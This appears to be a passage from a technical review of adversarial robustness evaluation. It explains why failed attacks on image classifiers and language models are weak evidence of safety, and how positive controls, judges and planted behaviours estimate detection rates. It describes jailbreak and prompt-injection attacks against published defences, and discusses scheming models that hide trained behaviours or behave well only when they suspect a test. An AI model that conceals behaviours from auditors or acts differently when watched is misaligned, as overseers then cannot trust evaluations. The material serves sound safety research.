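The researchers who listed five signs of gradient obfuscation warned that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) say in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers nonetheless began to treat it as a sufficient test. They object that a defence can obfuscate its gradients without showing the five signs.

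### Six indicators of attack failure

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) shows how to automate this kind of diagnosis. It identifies six ways a gradient attack can fail and gives an indicator for each that a program can compute from the model and the attack's record.

| What goes wrong | Indicator | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing or numerically broken | The gradient is zero, or computing it returns an error | Approximate the broken component with a smooth one |
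| The gradient is too noisy to follow | Tiny changes to the input change the loss by 10 per cent or more on average | Average over many random variations |
| The attack finds a success but returns a later failure | The record contains a success that the final answer lacks | Keep the best candidate |
| The attack stops too early | The loss is still falling noticeably in the last ten steps | Take more steps or larger ones |
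| The attack targets a stand-in that omits part of the defence | The result beats the stand-in but not the real target | Attack the whole defence |
| The attack gets stuck in a region without successes | It fails even with no limit on the size of the change | Change the loss |

(The loss is the quantity the attack tries to make small, so a falling loss means progress.)

The third fault is only a bookkeeping error, but Pintor and colleagues found it in the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks. In the original attack on one defence, it affected 33 per cent of the images.

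They tested the indicators on seven published defences, most of which other researchers had already shown to be weaker than first reported. In the original evaluations, robust accuracy (the share of images a model still classifies correctly under attack) was between 32 and 95 per cent. At least one indicator fired in every case, and repairing the attacks lowered robust accuracy to between 0 and 9 per cent. No indicator fired on two evaluations that they considered sound.

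Pintor and colleagues knew beforehand that most of these evaluations were faulty, so this was a fairly easy test of the method. They also tried it on six newer models, where only the last indicator fired. Even with no limit on the size of the change, the attacks failed on two to ten of the ten images they tried for each model. Success was certainly possible on those images, so the attacks were defective. Pintor and colleagues did not repair them, so the real robustness of the six models remained unknown.

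If none of the six indicators detects a problem, that does not prove the model is robust either. Pintor and colleagues compare the indicators to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but cannot show that a program has none.

### Aiming at a proxy

A search can fail even when the optimiser works well, because its objective differs from the attacker's goal. Attacks on language models often maximise the probability that the reply opens with a fixed phrase of agreement, because that is easy to compute. In one of Geisler and colleagues' examples, such an attack made the model Gemma 1.1 7B more than 60 per cent likely to open with the chosen phrase, but the model then completed the reply harmlessly. Further optimisation would have made the phrase more likely without necessarily making the reply more harmful.

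A fixed phrase also favours some models over others. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that nearly all the phrases in common use follow the same "Sure, here..." template. A model that would naturally agree in different words is harder to push towards the template, so it looks more robust than it is.

Geisler and colleagues tested how much the objective matters using Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a standard attack that appends a string to a request and improves the string step by step. They replaced the fixed phrase with their judge-based objective and left the attack's other settings unchanged. On 200 harmful requests from the public benchmark HarmBench, the success rate rose from 35 to 73 per cent on Llama 3 8B and from 32 to 56 per cent on Llama 2 7B. Each step takes more computing time with the new objective, but on Llama 3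 8B the new version still succeeded more often at most of the running times they compared.

The most striking result concerns circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to break off into nonsense when it starts to produce harmful content. According to the paper's abstract, the new objective raised the success rate against this defence from 2 to 50 per cent. Under the same conditions as the 2 per cent figure, the new objective reached 23 per cent. To reach 50, the experimenters gave the attack harmful replies already obtained from the undefended model, and counted only the requests on which the attack on that model had succeeded. If those were the 73 per cent of requests on which the new attack succeeded against plain Llama 3 8B, and all the others would have failed, the rate over the full set would be a little over a third.

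Even the rise from 2 to 23 per cent changes how one should read the first result, because an evaluator who had run only the standard attack would have seen it fail 98 per cent of the time and might have credited the defence. Evaluators can catch this error by reading the outputs that scored best on the proxy. If the model repeatedly agrees to the request but does not carry it out, the attack has been optimising the wrong thing.

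### Winning inputs outside the search

A search can miss a weakness if its settings exclude inputs that the threat model permits. If such a search finds nothing, a claim of robustness goes further than the evidence. Excluding inputs that the threat model also rules out does not cause this problem.

Searches often leave out kinds of input that the model accepts. According to Beyer and colleagues, the usual public sets of harmful requests consist mostly of short, single messages in English with very repetitive wording. Yet attacks that only translate a request or change its tense have succeeded against models, and some models seem less robust over several turns of conversation. A search limited to single English messages therefore provides little evidence about the robustness of a chat assistant that accepts long conversations in any language.

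Experimenters also often score only one reply per input, generated by always choosing the model's most probable next token (a word or part of a word). Real assistants usually choose at random among likely tokens. Suppose an input draws a refusal 90 per cent of the time and a harmful answer the other 10 per cent. The single reply will probably be a refusal, and the experimenters will record the attack as failed. But a user who sent the same input 20 times would have an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

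A search can also produce successes that should not count. Beyer and colleagues found that two widely used attack implementations often fail to filter out control tokens that an ordinary user could not send. Successes that depend on such tokens fall outside the threat model.

These limits are usually easy to find because they are set in the search configuration. The evaluator can relax them one at a time and rerun the search. If the success rate rises sharply when a particular limit is relaxed, the null result depended on that limit, and any claim based on that result has to state the limit.

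### Too little effort, or a bad start

A search can miss a weakness because it stops too soon. One defence that Pintor and colleagues re-examined had been tested with only ten optimiser steps. With 100 steps, its robust accuracy fell from 48 per cent to zero. An evaluator can detect this problem by plotting the best score so far against the number of steps. If the search stopped too soon, the curve will still be improving when the run ends.

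A level curve is harder to interpret. The search may have reached the best possible score, or it may be stuck where every small change makes the score worse, even though a much better candidate exists elsewhere. Repeating the search from different starting points can help distinguish these cases, because if the final scores vary widely, the search was probably getting stuck. Better starting material may explain part of the rise from 23 to 50 per cent in the circuit-breaker experiment, but the figures cannot show how much because the set of requests changed at the same time.

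Software faults that produce no error message can also waste some of the budget. A language model's input format requires spaces and control tokens in particular places. In a test on Llama 2 7B, Beyer and colleagues found that an attack's success rate fell by 28 per cent when its target phrase did not match this format. The misplaced token is often invisible in the printed text, so they advise checking the tokens themselves.

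Ordinary set-up choices also affect an attack's success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B in several configurations that a careful researcher might have picked, varying the template that formats the conversation, the filter on permitted tokens and the model's numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71 to 85 per cent, and fell to 47 per cent when they left out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. None of these rates was close to zero, but on a harder objective, where successes are already rare, a drop of that size could reduce a few successes to none.

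### Attacks that ignore the defence

An attack developed against one model may fail on another because it doesn't account for the second model's defence. One of the seven image defences compresses each picture before classifying it. Its designers could not compute a gradient through the compression, so they attacked the model without it and then tried the resulting images on the defended version. When Pintor and colleagues re-ran that evaluation, robust accuracy was 74 per cent. It fell to 1 per cent when they included an approximation of the compression in the attack and changed the attack's objective. Many of the original images had fooled the undefended model but not the defended one, a sign that the attack had not accounted for the compression.

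Sometimes a search fails because the defence has adapted to that kind of attack. R2D2, a language model hardened against jailbreaks, was trained against GCG, which tries to make the model begin its reply with particular phrases. Beyer and colleagues report that R2D2 also holds up fairly well against other attacks that aim for the same phrases. It remains vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request based on the target's replies. If a report showed that R2D2 had withstood several attacks, but all of them aimed for those phrases, the results would be little more evidence of robustness than a single test.

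The number of attacks tried is a poor guide to how thoroughly a team has tested a defence. It is more useful to ask what each attack assumes and whether the defender trained against that assumption. If every failed attack relies on the same assumption, someone needs to try an attack that works without it.

### Judges that miss or misread successes

A search can fail because its judge makes errors. If the judge misses successful attacks, the search records them as failures. If it labels harmless outputs as harmful, the attack usually looks more effective than it is, but an optimiser that follows the judge's scores may also use its budget on harmless outputs that score highly.

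*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four language-model judges with 6,642 human labels, on outputs from five kinds of attack against four models. In a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges performed close to chance. For example, the HarmBench judge correctly classified about 45 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain harmful requests, and about 58 per cent of a larger Gemma model's. Neither moving the threshold for "harmful" nor averaging the judges' scores solved the problem.

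People labelled only outputs that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the judges would probably do better than those near-chance figures on the full set of attack outputs. More importantly for null results, nobody checked the outputs that StrongREJECT had passed as safe, so the experiment cannot show how often that judge missed a successful attack.

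The paper does give strong evidence of false alarms. It reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless outputs but labels these 78 and 22 per cent, so the percentages are swapped relative to the counts. It also reports that the number of samples falls as the harm rating rises, which supports the counts. If the counts are right, only about 22 per cent of the outputs that StrongREJECT flagged were harmful. The human ratings also stayed largely flat as the attacks progressed, which suggests that much of the optimisation was not making the outputs more harmful.

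One of the five attacks was Geisler and colleagues' own, which is guided directly by a judge. In their experiments, they used the same judge to guide GCG and to determine whether it had succeeded. They inspected random examples and saw no systematic problem, but noticed that the circuit-breaker model often stuttered late in its replies. Beyer and colleagues cite earlier work which found that judges produce more false positives on models with this defence. Some of the 23 per cent may therefore be judge error, and measuring how much would require hand-labelling.

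Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 outputs by hand for each new attack or defence. For a null result, that sample should include outputs the judge marked as failed attacks, since any successes it missed will be among them.

Some missed successes never reach the judge at all. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe testing tools that record an attempt as failed whenever the scorer cannot evaluate it, for instance because a call returned an error or the reply was in an unsupported format. They expect this to happen more often when an attack is working, since harmful replies are more likely to arrive blocked, cut short or hedged. If so, the tool makes the target look safest exactly where it is weakest. They recommend reporting such attempts separately, as *GreyZone* does. (A block by the target's own filter is different, because there the defence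 has done its job.)

To reduce false alarms, Noumi and colleagues propose having a second, independent judge recheck everything the first one flags. With the error rates they assume for illustration, this raises the share of reported successes that are real from 14 to 57 per cent, but it lowers the chance that a real success is reported from 90 to about 77 per cent, because both judges must now flag it. When a whole search may produce only one or two successes, it is safer for a person to read everything the first judge flags.

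### Targets that recognise a test

A search can also miss a weakness because of the target itself, which may behave differently when it recognises a test. Beyer and colleagues raise this possibility when discussing objections to their position. They cite experiments in which a model deceptively changed its outputs after reading a fictitious description of its situation that gave it an incentive to do so.

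Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued in 2024 that behavioural red-teaming is unlikely to provide clear, strong evidence that a model is not scheming, or secretly working against its developers while appearing to cooperate. A scheming model has a reason to behave well whenever an input might be a test, and to wait until it is confident that an opportunity is real. To catch it, evaluators would have to fake such an opportunity convincingly. If they cannot, q1 is close to zero however many inputs they try, and the model's good behaviour is almost no evidence that it is not scheming.

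The best reply is that a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test must also pass up real opportunities to misbehave that look like tests. Realistic tests can therefore support a narrower claim, that the model behaves well in situations it cannot distinguish from those tests. They might also expose a scheming model. If it had an independent 5 per cent chance of mistaking each test for a real opportunity, 60 tests would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it at least once.

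The weak point of the reply is the word "independently", because all 60 tests may share some artificial feature that reveals they are tests, and then they count as one. The reply also fails for opportunities that no test can imitate, such as those that come with evidence an evaluator could not forge. So the disagreement depends largely on how closely tests can resemble the situations in which a scheming model would act. Imperfect resemblance is a much bigger problem for evidence about scheming than for evidence about jailbreaks, where the usual worry is that someone can manipulate the model, whether or not it has plans of its own.

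Evaluators can check whether a model recognises tests by giving it the same task in versions that range from obviously artificial to highly realistic. If it behaves worse as the realism increases, the artificial versions made it look safer than it is. If its behaviour stays the same, being tested may not affect it, or it may have recognised every version as a test. Evaluators cannot tell which explanation is right from the outputs alone. This is one reason Beyer and colleagues suggest that the field might do better to study what happens inside the model.

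## Testing the search on targets known to be beatable

A red team can check whether its search would have detected a weakness by running the same search on a target known to have one, called a positive control. Similarly, a chemist who tests river water for lead also tests a sample with lead added. If the test misses the added lead, a negative result for the river is not evidence that the water is free of lead. In red-teaming, the share of control campaigns that succeed is an estimate of q1, the detection probability used in the update formula.

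A harder objective needs two kinds of control. An *attainability check* tests whether any input could meet the objective, usually by removing the target's safeguards. A *findability check* tests whether this search can find a success that exists, so it needs a target where someone has planted a success or proved that one exists.

### Whether anything can meet the objective

The red team with the 1,000 candidates wanted usable answers to more than three-quarters of its disallowed requests. Suppose that, even without its safeguards, the model could give usable answers to only 60 per cent of them. Then no candidate could meet the objective, so the search was bound to fail. The assistant would be safe by that standard, but not because of its safeguards, and the result would not apply to a more capable model with the same safeguards.

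In 2023, Carlini and colleagues used an altered image to make a model give advice on getting away with murder, which it had previously refused to do. The advice was poor, probably because the model was not capable of better. A judge that required usable advice would have recorded the attack as a failure, even though it had defeated the model's safety training.

The team can check whether success is attainable by sending the plain requests to a version of the model without safety training and scoring the replies with the same judge. This would also show if the judge is too strict to record any success.

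Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built such a comparison into the judge. They were testing monitors that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Their attack used a language model to rewrite each harmful request as a story, and they worried that the rewriting might make some requests harmless. So they gave the original request to a version of Gemini without safety training. The attack counted as a success only if the monitor missed the rewritten request and the reply to it was at least as harmful as that version's reply to the original. The threshold for success therefore depends on what the model can do, and if the unrestricted version gives a weak answer, an equally weak one may pass.

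An attainability check is not a test of the search, because a model without safeguards will often comply with a plain request.

### Planting a success for the attack to find

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a findability check for defended image classifiers. The attacks look for adversarial examples, and may change each pixel only up to a fixed limit. The check modifies the classifier so that a successful image certainly exists within the limit. For each test image, the experimenters:

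1. make (in most cases) 999 randomly altered copies that stay inside the limit, and one copy altered right up to it;
2. run all of these through the defended network and record what its second-to-last layer produces;
3. replace the last layer with a new one, trained to put the original and the 999 copies in one class and the copy at the limit in another, and skip the image if the new layer cannot separate them perfectly;
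4. run the original attack on the modified classifier, starting from the original image, to see whether it finds any permitted image in the other class;
5. run a random search with about as many tries, for comparison.

The copy at the limit is a success by construction, so an attack that finds nothing has missed a success that exists. The rest of the network is unchanged, so whatever hindered the attack on the real defence should still hinder it here. In Zimmermann and colleagues' test, an attack passes if it finds a success for at least 95 per cent of the images.

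Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original evaluations of 11 failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two. In the original evaluation of one of these two, the classifier still labelled 60 per cent of images correctly under attack. The same attack succeeded on only 4 per cent of images when run on the modified classifier, because a coding error let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. With the error fixed and 75 optimiser steps instead of 20, the attack passed the test perfectly and cut the unmodified defence's accuracy to 1 per cent or less.

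The other newly broken defence used a detector to reject suspicious images. An attack must fool the classifier and avoid the detector, but the detector may rarely reject anything on the modified task, so an attack that ignores it could pass the test by luck. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added an inverted test, in which the attack must find an image that the detector rejects. The original attack, which ignored the detector, scored 26 per cent on the regular test and 63 per cent on the inverted one. A new attack that accounted for the detector scored 99 per cent and reduced accuracy on the real defence from 99 to below 12 per cent.

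The two evaluations that passed were also faulty. In one, the attack worked properly, but the evaluators had aimed it at the wrong label, so it sometimes corrected images the classifier had already mislabelled. The test could not reveal this because the modified classifier never mislabels the starting image. In the other, the test was so easy that random search passed it more than 75 per cent of the time. Passing the test is necessary for trusting a null result, but these cases show that it is not sufficient.

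An attack that breaks a defence still counts as a success if it fails the test. Four of the stronger attacks that broke these defences scored below 95 per cent on it. The test matters when an attack on the real target finds nothing.

Zimmermann and colleagues could also adjust the difficulty by changing how close the new classifier's dividing line lay to the planted image. They advise starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds, then comparing the attack with random search at that setting. The comparison is essential because evaluators can keep making the test easier until their own attack passes. If random search does about as well, passing is not evidence that the attack is strong.

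Evaluators can make a similar comparison without planting anything. Kramár and colleagues gave an attacking model ten turns per request, with feedback after each one. Across 100 requests, it succeeded less often than ten independent repetitions of its first turn would have. The feedback was not helping, so a null result from the ten-turn version would have been no stronger evidence of robustness than a null result from repetition.

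### How Carlini and colleagues tested text attacks in 2023

Carlini and colleagues applied the same idea to ARCA and GBDA, the two automated attacks that had mostly failed against Vicuna, an aligned chat model whose training discouraged toxic output. The attacks could choose up to 30 tokens of a user's message. ARCA succeeded 6 per cent of the time when its tokens came before the user's question and 8 per cent when they came after it. GBDA's success rates were 0 and 1 per cent.

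When the tokens came before the question, ARCA succeeded only 2 per cent of the time on LLaMA, a chat model without that training, so its failure on Vicuna is little evidence that the training worked. When the tokens came after the question, it succeeded 61 per cent of the time on LLaMA and 8 per cent on Vicuna, which is much better evidence that the training made this attack harder.

To test whether the attacks could miss existing solutions, the researchers built test cases with GPT-2, an older model small enough to search by brute force. They put many different short sequences in front of a Wikipedia passage and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. After "Barack", for example, the next token is almost always "Obama", but if the preceding words open a bracket just before the name, GPT-2 may close the bracket instead. The researchers chose rare continuations like this one, with a probability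 of about one in a million, as the targets. Brute force had already found a sequence that produced each target, so every case had a solution.

The attacks then had to find a solution of their own. At first they could use only as many tokens as the brute-force search had used, which was between 2 and 20. The researchers then gave them more room:

| Tokens the attack may use | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
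| Same number as brute force | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

The better attack missed more than two-thirds of the cases, even with ten times the tokens. Carlini and colleagues concluded that such attacks were too weak to show whether aligned models were robust.

The conclusion holds, but 11.1 per cent is not an estimate of q1 for the toxicity objective. On GPT-2 itself, ARCA produced the toxic phrase 67 or 84 per cent of the time, depending on where its tokens were placed, so the test cases were much harder for it than the original task. The researchers acknowledge that the attacks were not designed for a task this hard. The control shows that ARCA often misses solutions, but not how often it would miss one on Vicuna.

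Carlini and colleagues looked for evidence that successful text attacks might exist on aligned models by testing models that accept images as well as text. Attacks through the image succeeded every time on all four models they tried, including one trained with human feedback to behave well. Images are easier to optimise because pixel values can change in tiny steps, whereas text has to change a whole token at a time. An image can also put a model into a state that no text can produce, so this result did not prove that a text attack existed. They conjectured that a better text attack might succeed.

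Later text attacks proved them right. GCG appeared the same year, and with Geisler and colleagues' judge-based objective it succeeded on most harmful requests against an aligned model. Kramár and colleagues also point to PAIR, and to attacks that fill a long prompt with hundreds of harmful examples. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a language model trained for red-teaming that had some success against every model it trained against. People may still find kinds of attack that it misses. The 2023 failure rates are therefore a poor guide to what text attacks can do now.

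### Planted behaviours

More recent controls test whole audits. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. They also trained the models not to disclose the behaviour when asked, and confirmed that every model displayed its behaviour more than the original Llama did. This check matters because an audit that finds nothing is correct if the training failed to produce the behaviour.

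An auditing agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about what the model was hiding. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits per model with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits. With the best tool, which had a second model write varied openings for the target to continue, it succeeded in 58 per cent.

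So with the best tool available, this auditor would miss about two hidden behaviours in five. These figures estimate q1 but not q0. The agent has to submit ten guesses whatever it finds, so its success rate on models with planted behaviours does not show how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, avoided part of this problem by giving auditors pairs of models. One team trained two similar models and planted an undesired behaviour in one of them, and another team had to identify which, so guessing would be right half the time. In one round, the compromised image classifiers labelled anything with a small red triangle as a truck. By comparing how the two models responded to adversarial images, the auditors identified the compromised one 82 per cent of the time, and every time once a hint led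 them to look only at trucks. When they added random noise to the images, they were right 58 per cent of the time. Another method was right in 11 of 15 cases, but guessing would do at least that well about 6 per cent of the time.

Language models were harder to audit. In one round, the compromised model generated claims that incurable diseases could be cured. After a hint to ask for stories about cancer patients, the auditors noticed that one model wrote more happy endings, but they never worked out what it had been trained to do.

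### What nine successes in ten are worth

Suppose the red team runs ten control campaigns, each from a fresh start on a different target with a planted weakness, and nine succeed. The natural estimate of q1 is 90 per cent. The Clopper-Pearson method, which Kaur recommends, gives an exact 95 per cent interval of 55 to 99.7 per cent.

The update depends heavily on where q1 falls in that interval. Suppose the team again starts at 80 per cent and takes q0 to be 0. One failed campaign then lowers its estimate of weakness to 29 per cent if q1 is 90 per cent, to 64 per cent if q1 is at the bottom of the interval, and to 1 per cent if q1 is at the top.

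The team can get a single figure by averaging over the possible values of q1. If it considered all values equally likely before the control campaigns, the average chance of missing a weakness after nine successes in ten is 2 in 12, or 17 per cent, rather than 10 per cent. The probability that the target is weak then falls to 40 per cent.

| Control campaigns | 95% interval for q1 | Probability of weakness after one failed search, across the interval | Averaged over q1 |
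|---|---|---|---|
| 9 successes in 10 | 55–99.7% | 64% to 1% | 40% |
| 27 successes in 30 | 73–98% | 51% to 8% | 33% |

Even ten successes in ten would lower the averaged figure only to 25 per cent. In general, after n successes in n control campaigns, one failed search divides the odds of weakness by n + 2, so a hundredfold reduction would take 98 control campaigns, all successful. A team with good independent evidence about its search could start from a more favourable assumption, but it would have to defend it.

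*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of attacking model and target. In the paper's 400 runs, Gemini Flash-Lite fully exploited the target 85 per cent of the time and Claude did so 61 per cent of the time, although API failures cut some of Claude's runs short. A single run with either model could easily have failed on a target known to be vulnerable.

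The table uses q0 = 0. Kaur suggests using an upper bound for q0 when nobody can measure it. With a bound of 10 per cent, the averaged figure for nine successes in ten rises from 40 to 43 per cent.

The interval covers only sampling error, not the possibility that the real weakness differs from the planted ones. Using ordinary chat, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a planted habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. A team that used the first behaviour as its control would put q1 at 94 per cent, and one failed search would lower its estimated probability of a weakness from 80 to 20 per cent. With the second as the control, q1 would be 27 per cent and the estimated probability would fall only to 75 per cent. Running more audits on either behaviour would narrow the interval but would not show which one the real weakness resembles.

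### Whether planted weaknesses are too easy

A planted weakness may be easier to find than a natural one, because planting can leave traces. In the medical round of Balappanawar and colleagues' game, the auditors saw at once that only one of the two models had LoRA modules, which are small sets of added weights used to retrain a model with little compute. The modules identified the altered model but revealed nothing about its behaviour.

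The success rate also depends on how the behaviours are planted. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours in two ways, by training models on documents that described them or on conversations that demonstrated them. Their best tool succeeded in about 85 per cent of audits on the models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58 per cent, which implies about 31 per cent on the models trained on conversations. A team could therefore get a misleadingly high q1 just by choosing the planting method that makes behaviours easier to detect.

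But a planted weakness can also be harder to find than a natural one. The GPT-2 cases were harder for ARCA than making GPT-2 produce a toxic phrase, and four of the attacks that failed Zimmermann and colleagues' test broke the real defences anyway. The objection is therefore a reason to measure how difficult a control is. If a search misses an easy plant, its null result on the real target deserves little trust, but finding one shows only that the search is not completely broken.

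Natural weaknesses can also serve as controls. A team can run its search on an older model with a known jailbreak, as long as the searchers haven't been told what it is, or on any target that another attacker has beaten. *GreyZone* lets automated red-teaming services attack the same 46 scenarios in ten real applications, and a separate program checks whether each attack worked. Any scenario that one service beats can then serve as a control for the others. Known weaknesses are a biased sample, though, because they are the ones that somebody managed to find.

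If the real target behaves differently when it recognises a test and the control does not, choosing a different weakness for the control won't help. Kaur points out that q1 measured on the control will then be too high. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, which makes them more realistic in one respect, but a model that has learned not to admit to a behaviour may still display it during an audit. Some of their models did, and the agent reliably identified behaviours such as flattery from ordinary replies.

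### Matching the control to the harder objective

A control can also be too easy because it tests the wrong objective. The red team would make this mistake if it used its 40 easy successes as evidence that its search works on the harder objective.

Zimmermann and colleagues showed that an easy control can mislead. They ran three attacks on one defence. The weakest left the classifier with 32 per cent accuracy, the next with 8 per cent, and the strongest with less than 1 per cent. In the control, when they made the planted success harder to find, the two weaker attacks succeeded less often, while the strongest still succeeded every time. An evaluator who used only the easier settings would have seen much less difference between the attacks.

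A search can succeed perfectly on an easy objective and fail completely on a harder one for the same target. Once the auditors looked only at trucks, the adversarial-image method identified every compromised classifier, but it never reconstructed the red triangle that triggered the misbehaviour. Its perfect score would not have supported a claim that a model contained no trigger of some other kind, because the test measured a different skill.

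The red team therefore needs control models on which the harder objective itself is known to be attainable. One group could train copies of the assistant to give usable answers to most of the disallowed requests whenever they arrive in a particular form, and a separate group that does not know the form could run the search. The first group should make some forms much rarer than others and measure how often random candidates hit each one. If the search reliably finds forms that one random candidate in 1,000 would hit, but misses those that one in 100,000 would hit, its failure on the real assistant is good evidence only that the assistant lacks the more common kind of weakness.

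## What happened to defences first reported as unbeaten

Every update in the earlier examples needed a prior, and the red team usually started at 80 per cent without explaining why. One way to choose a prior is to count how many defences that had resisted their designers' attacks were later broken. Two groups have done this on a large scale, one in 2020 and one in 2025, and neither found a defence as robust as first reported.

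### Thirteen defences re-tested in 2020

Researchers who defended image classifiers had learned from the trouble with obfuscated gradients that an attack which ignores the defence is a poor test. They moved to adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimated that designers had tested almost no new defences this way in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team wanted to know whether the better-tested defences were robust.

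They chose 13, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, all from papers that leading machine-learning conferences had accepted. Each had to illustrate a clear idea, and when two seemed likely to fail for the same reason, they took only one. They reported the result for every defence on their original list. All 13 fell short of their designers' claims, and the designers of 12 confirmed the findings (the others did not reply). For five of them, the paper gives the classifier's accuracy under attack before and after:

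| Defence | Earlier attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error Correcting Codes | 57% | 5% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup Inference | 57% | 44% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, first version | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, second version | 55% | 37% |

Five of the other eight ended at 1.5 per cent or below.

Most of the fall in Ensemble Diversity's accuracy under attack required no new technique. The original evaluation used attacks of only ten small steps. Taking more and larger steps and repeating the attack a few times cut accuracy from 48 to 7 per cent. Only the final drop, from 7 per cent to zero, required an attack that did not exist when the defence was published.

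Adaptive attacks had therefore changed how designers tested their defences, but attacks called "adaptive" were not always good tests. Mixup Inference's designers had run an adaptive attack that did no better than ordinary ones, because it averaged the results of several attacks that each ignored the defence's random step. Other designers reused attacks that had been adaptive against someone else's defence. Tramèr and colleagues object that, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it, and they regard surviving a list of known attacks as only a sanity check. AutoAttack, then the leading automated suite of attacks, had been run on four of the same defences, and it only partly beat two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

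### Twelve language-model defences re-tested in 2025

Language models are harder to test than image classifiers. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody has a formal definition of a harmful reply and that attackers may send almost any input. Researchers can check an attack on an image classifier by removing every limit on it and seeing whether it then succeeds. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) explains that this check does not carry over directly to language models, because even unlimited attacks on them could fail without a lot of manual work.

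In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 language-model defences, most of which were first reported to have attack success rates near zero. Some defend against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent acts against its user.

The researchers put far more effort into the attacks than the defences' designers had. One method, called search, had a language model repeatedly rewrite its most promising attempts, with up to 800 queries for each test case. Another used reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model by rewarding attempts that come closer to success. It ran 32 sessions of five attempts on each case, and the attacking model had the designers' description of the defence. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500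 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They checked the successes by hand to rule out attacks that only exploited flaws in the scoring rule.

Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded every time against two defences that work by retraining the model, circuit breakers and StruQ, and 98 per cent of the time against RPO, which adds a protective prompt. The reported success rate for attackers against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, was 2 per cent, but search raised it to 96 per cent. Data Sentinel, a detector reported to miss almost nothing, failed to stop the attacker from switching the model to a different task, which the model then did with over 80 per cent accuracy.

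The other seven defences can be added to any model. The next table shows attack success rates on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, with each defence applied to two models. "Fixed" is a standard attack that comes with the benchmark.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
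| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

(The Protect AI row leaves out some attack goals that the filter happens to make impossible, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.)

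Against GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack scored zero in every row, including the row with no defence. A designer who added a defence to GPT-5 Mini and ran only this attack would have recorded a perfect result even if the defence did nothing. The undefended row is a positive control, and the fixed attack fails it. On Gemini, the fixed attack does work against the undefended model, so the zeros for PIGuard and MELON mean that those defences stopped it, although they did not stop the search.

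The table also shows partial protection. With GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75 to 47 per cent. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini's resistance, but they did not test this. PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39 per cent of its ordinary tasks with the filter in place, compared with 74 per cent without it.

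The competitors beat every challenge. People and the search both attacked 29 of the same scenarios. At least one person succeeded on every one, while the search succeeded on 69 per cent. The comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search.

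The 29 scenarios are more useful as a control for interpreting a null result. The humans beat all of them, so the search's 69 per cent success rate estimates its probability of finding an attack that exists, given a budget of 800 queries. If such a search fails once, the odds that a scenario is beatable fall to about 31 per cent of their previous value. The true detection probability could easily be anywhere between about 50 and 85 per cent if the scenarios were independent, and the range is probably wider because they share defences and models.

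A defence can also make successful attacks much rarer and still be beaten. In one pair of challenges on a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1 per cent of human submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4 per cent succeeded with it. A reader might judge MELON effective from the second figure alone, or useless from the list of beaten challenges alone.

### Better attacks on the same targets

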